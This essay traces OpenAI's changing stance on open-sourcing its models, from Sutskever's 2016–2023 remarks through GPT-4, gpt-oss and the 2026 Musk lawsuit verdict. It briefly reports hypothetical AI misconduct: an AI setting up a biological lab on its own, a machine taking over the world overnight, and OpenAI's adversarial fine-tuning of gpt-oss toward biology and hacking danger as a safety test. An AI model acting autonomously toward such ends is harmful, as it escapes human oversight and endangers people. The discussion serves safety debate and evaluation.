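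In texts to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and others, Sutskever wrote that his "trepidation around open source" was that OpenAI was treating it as "a side show". As an example, he said OpenAI was not going far enough "to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI. Without that example, his complaint is easy to misread as concern for openness as an ideal.

Murati wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible and set standards for developers, and she thought this would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she wrote that rushing something out within a couple of weeks because Stability was about to release a similar model was "not in line at all with my motivations".

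These messages weaken the safety explanation for withholding GPT-3. If Altman was willing to give away an equally capable model in October 2022, fear of misuse can't have been the main reason for still withholding the original. He may have been more worried in 2020 and relaxed after two years of watching what customers did with the API. Sutskever's texts don't contradict his 2016 plan for OpenAI to share everything until AGI was closer. He still saw a competitive benefit in sharing, though it was now damage to a rival rather than recruitment.

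OpenAI didn't release the model Altman had described. At the end of November it launched ChatGPT, which people could use for free but couldn't download.

### GPT-4 and "the competitive phase"

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. In the Charter, it had expected to publish less only because of safety and security. Now it also cited competition, without saying which reason mattered more or which details it withheld for each. It offered to share more with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

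The pattern of what OpenAI withheld is more informative than the clause:

| Model | Method | Trained model | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Published | Withheld, then released over nine months | Misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Published | Available through the API, with a copy for Microsoft | Income, size, misuse |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Withheld | Available through the API and a ChatGPT subscription | Competition and safety |

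OpenAI published the method behind GPT-2 but held back the finished model, which made sense if it feared spammers and propagandists. With GPT-4, it kept the method secret and let anyone with a credit card use the finished model under its supervision. Keeping the method secret did little to stop spammers, who could never have afforded to train such a model, but it did hinder Google, Anthropic and other well-funded laboratories.

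There is also a safety argument for hindering competitors. In a long companion document about GPT-4's risks, OpenAI wrote that a race between AI developers could lower safety standards and speed up AI development, which it called "acceleration risk". Forecasters it consulted about the launch thought that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and announcing it more quietly would reduce this risk. The document doesn't make clear how far OpenAI followed the advice. A laboratory that took the risk very seriously would presumably have been reluctant to launch a product that its competitors felt they had to match.

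The day after the launch, Sutskever was more candid than the report, telling James Vincent of The Verge that competition was still a more important reason than safety for withholding details. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

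Sutskever gave a fuller account to a Stanford audience in Stanford eCorner's clip *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, dated 26 April 2023. He said the best argument for open source was that it prevented a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology. The long-term argument against it was that an AI might one day set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including renting the space and hiring the technicians. He thought that releasing a model would become obviously irresponsible at some level of ability. The interviewer then asked whether that reasoning had really driven OpenAI's decision, or whether the company had needed Microsoft's money. Sutskever answered that models weren't yet capable enough for safety to be the driver, and said, "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase."

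This is probably the best statement of motive in the record. The interviewer offered him the flattering answer, and he rejected it. He had written the 2016 email, so he knew the original plan, and nobody had sued yet. However, he did not answer the question about Microsoft, and he spoke for himself rather than for Altman or Brockman, who may have weighed the reasons differently.

His answer also departs from the plan. In 2016 he had described sharing research at first, which would help with recruitment, and sharing less later for safety. He hadn't mentioned a period in between when OpenAI would keep its research secret to compete. Yet his long-term view had hardly changed in seven years. He still believed the safety argument and said it didn't apply yet, so he hadn't invented it to excuse a commercial decision.

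Sutskever's later statement that "We were wrong" is less reliable. It suggests that OpenAI once believed in open-sourcing even very powerful AI and later learned better. Altman and Musk had talked to reporters in 2015 as if they held that belief, but three weeks after the launch Sutskever wrote that not sharing the science was "totally OK". He may have been speaking later for the company as a whole, or he may have misremembered a change in OpenAI's public statements as a change in his own beliefs.

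### The return to open weights in 2025

On 31 January 2025 Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. Eleven days earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests.

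In August OpenAI released two models under the name gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. People can download and adapt an open-weight model, but they don't get the data or most of the methods used to train it. The smaller gpt-oss model could run on a good laptop, much as Altman had proposed in 2022. OpenAI said open models would help people who needed to run AI on their own machines, organisations with little money, and safety researchers. It also wanted the world to build on models made in the United States.

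OpenAI took the risk of misuse more seriously than its rivals generally did. Altman postponed the release in July for more safety tests, saying that the company couldn't take the models back once they were out. Its researchers acted as an attacker might and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, but it still fell short of the level OpenAI classed as high risk. This was an improvement on the release of GPT-2, for which OpenAI never named a level of risk at which it would stop.

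The tests explain why OpenAI thought it could release the models, but not why it wanted to after more than five years. Competition from free Chinese models and the wish to have developers build on American ones explain that better. OpenAI still hadn't released GPT-3, which was far weaker than gpt-oss, so safety was by then a poor reason for withholding it. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI saw any point in releasing an obsolete model, or perhaps the company was worried about copyrighted text in the training data.

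### What Musk alleged about open source

Musk's first complaint, filed in a California state court in February 2024, described a "founding agreement" under which OpenAI would be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and would not keep technology secret for commercial reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported his claim that closeness to Microsoft had undermined the mission of creating open-source technology free of undue corporate influence. The Decoder reported that he also alleged OpenAI was keeping GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, not for safety.

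Musk's lawyers were therefore conceding that safety could justify secrecy. If this complaint had gone to trial, the court might have had to decide which motive explained the secrecy around GPT-4, and Sutskever's remark about the competitive phase would have been strong evidence for Musk. But Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. By the end of the 2026 trial, the jury was considering claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

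Open source remained in the case as part of OpenAI's alleged charitable mission. In his opening statement, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked jurors to consider whether that mission was to develop "safe AI open-sourced for the good of humanity" (The Ringer, 2026). He compared OpenAI to a museum whose shop had sold the Picassos, which were now locked away where nobody could see them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Molo said in closing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first, "as required by OpenAI's founding charter".

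That overstates the original certificate, in which OpenAI promised only to "seek" to open-source its technology "when applicable". Molo also treated open source and safety as parts of one promise, although the founders had received an argument in January 2016 that the two would eventually conflict.

### How OpenAI used the 2016 email

OpenAI's main answer on this point was that Musk had known all along. As evidence, it cited Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", which it had quoted in its March 2024 post. The post's main text omitted the recruitment clause and began the quotation after Sutskever's warning about a hard takeoff. Anyone who read only the main text therefore saw neither his competitive reason for sharing nor his safety reason for sharing less. Sutskever's reasons were irrelevant to OpenAI's legal argument, which depended on Musk's consent.

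The recruitment clause became public anyway, and within days TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from the full sentence that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". That is a fair reading of Sutskever's parenthesis but less fair to Altman and Musk, who had argued in public that spreading AI would limit any one owner's power.

The email is good evidence that Musk once accepted the principle of sharing less, but a much weaker defence of what OpenAI actually withheld. Musk was complaining about GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't treat as AGI, since its agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from the licence but covered its existing models. Sutskever had written of sharing less as AGI got closer, but he meant because of the danger, and in 2023 he said that danger wasn't yet the reason. This weakens the reply OpenAI could make, that GPT-4 was closer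 to AGI.

### Testimony from Musk

When Musk was asked how much money he had given, he told the jury that he had come up with the company's name, "which means open source", according to the live reports by Lopatto and Robertson (2026) for The Verge. The judge told him to answer the question. His statement fits his "Freemind" emails of 2015, but not his "Yup" in reply to Sutskever's email, which defined "Open" as sharing the benefits.

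OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt raised the "Yup" email in cross-examination on 30 April. He then asked whether xAI, Musk's own AI company, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model. "No, but it will," Musk said. xAI had open-sourced the first Grok in March 2024, about two weeks after Musk sued OpenAI, so he had some basis for the promise. But he was keeping his best models private while they were commercially valuable, which is what he accused OpenAI of doing. He also agreed that the safety risk he saw in for-profit AI companies applied to xAI.

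Savitt implied that Musk's worries about safety "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel", as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) put it. This makes Musk less credible about his own motives, but it has no bearing on Altman's or Sutskever's. Musk could also be a hypocrite and still be right that someone else broke a promise.

Musk testified that when he called the Microsoft deal hypocritical in 2020, Altman "reassured me they were staying on mission", and that this was why he hadn't sued. Altman's texts don't contain those words, though the two men had agreed to talk and Altman may have said it then. Musk's memory needs particular care here because by 2026 he badly needed it to answer OpenAI's argument that he had known enough to sue years earlier.

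OpenAI had the opposite interest. Its defence was stronger the earlier Musk had understood that the company was becoming less open, so its lawyers had good reason to emphasise early signs of secrecy and to present them as agreed policy.

### Testimony from the other founders

Brockman gave the most useful evidence on openness when he explained why OpenAI had not released the program that beat the world's best players at Dota 2 in 2017. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026) reports him saying that DeepMind was working on something similar with another game but "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to the decision. His testimony confirms that OpenAI was keeping some work secret to protect its lead while Musk was still on the board, as the program's harmlessness had already suggested.

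Brockman's admission also suited OpenAI, because it showed that secrecy began in Musk's time. But he could have made that point without naming a rival as part of the reason. The source is a reporter's summary that quotes only two words, and the event it describes had happened almost nine years earlier.

KTVU also reported that OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman whether the company had open-sourced "any of its technology" while Musk was there, and that he said no. That answer can't be right as reported, because OpenAI released Gym, Universe, Baselines and several trained models or algorithms in those years. KTVU's reporter was taking notes by hand or keyboard, so the quoted wording may be wrong. If the lawyer said "all" rather than "any", the answer would be accurate. Brockman also said that OpenAI open-sources some of its technology today. One example is gpt-oss, which was released before he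 testified.

He testified that when Musk left in February 2018, Musk planned to build AGI inside Tesla and keep it secret because shareholders wouldn't like it. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described the staff meeting at which Musk announced his departure. Achiam thought that Musk wanted to race toward AGI, and that this was "obviously unsafe and reckless". He said they didn't know at the time whether a machine left running overnight could take over the world by morning or whether that was science fiction. Achiam challenged Musk, who called him a jackass. Amodei later gave Achiam a trophy shaped like a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

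Achiam has an OpenAI stake worth more than $50 million and had an obvious interest in making Musk look careless, but the trophy seems an unlikely detail to invent. If his account is right, some of OpenAI's staff were worried about a hard takeoff and about racing two months before the company published the Charter, in which it promised to stop competing with a careful rival. In January 2016, Sutskever had discussed the worry about a hard takeoff but not the one about racing.

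Altman spoke mostly about control and money. He repeated the founders' original concern, that no one person should control AGI "no matter how good their intents are". He also said that if OpenAI chose not to commercialise some of its research for safety reasons, Microsoft couldn't commercialise it either. This limits Microsoft's influence, although OpenAI alone decides when the limit applies. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described a day spent largely on whether anyone could trust Altman. Musk's lawyers cited testimony against him from Murati, Sutskever and Toner.

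A remark in OpenAI's closing argument on 14 May could matter more than anything Altman himself said about openness, if KTVU's reporter heard it correctly. In the reporter's paraphrase, OpenAI removed "open source" from its certificate so that it "would not accelerate competitors' progress". The reporter attributes this to Altman and dates the change to 2022. The 2022 date is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's amended articles, which are dated April 2020 and contain the newer statement of purpose.

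Taken at face value, the remark gives a competitive motive for dropping the founding promise. But someone worried about an AI race might choose the same words, since Bostrom's objection to openness was that it helps competitors catch up. The remark also came from a lawyer, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers had reminded the jury two days earlier that lawyers' statements are not facts.

Sutskever would have been the best witness on the 2016 email, but he seems not to have been asked about it in front of the jury. His most quoted line, reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), was about OpenAI's corporate form: "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." The same updates put his stake in the company at about $7 billion. Even if he had answered directly about the email, he would have been recalling events from ten years earlier with a large financial interest in the company,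 so his remarks at Stanford would still be better evidence.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, since the law gave him two to three years, depending on the claim. He had argued that this period began only when OpenAI broke the trust. He testified that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 hadn't broken it, and that the company "looted" the nonprofit later. OpenAI could point to his messages, including one from October 2022 in which he called its $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch".

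The jury was advisory, so the decision formally belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the jury's finding at once, said substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that, on the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the time limits and never reached the allegations.

The court therefore did not decide why OpenAI became less open. It did not rule on whether the founders had acted for safety or for money, or whether they had ever owed anyone open-source technology. The outcome doesn't vindicate OpenAI's reasons, just as Musk's accusations don't disprove them.

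A ruling on the merits might not have settled the matter either, because the judge had kept most of the safety argument out of the courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). She excluded "issues of extinction" over the protests of Musk's lawyers, who said that AI could kill everyone. But a full hearing on that risk might have helped the defence, because it was Alexander's reason for thinking that OpenAI shouldn't publish everything.

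Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. Federal appeals often take a year or more, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. To win, Musk would first have to show that he sued in time, which depends on what he knew and when, not on why OpenAI stopped sharing its work.
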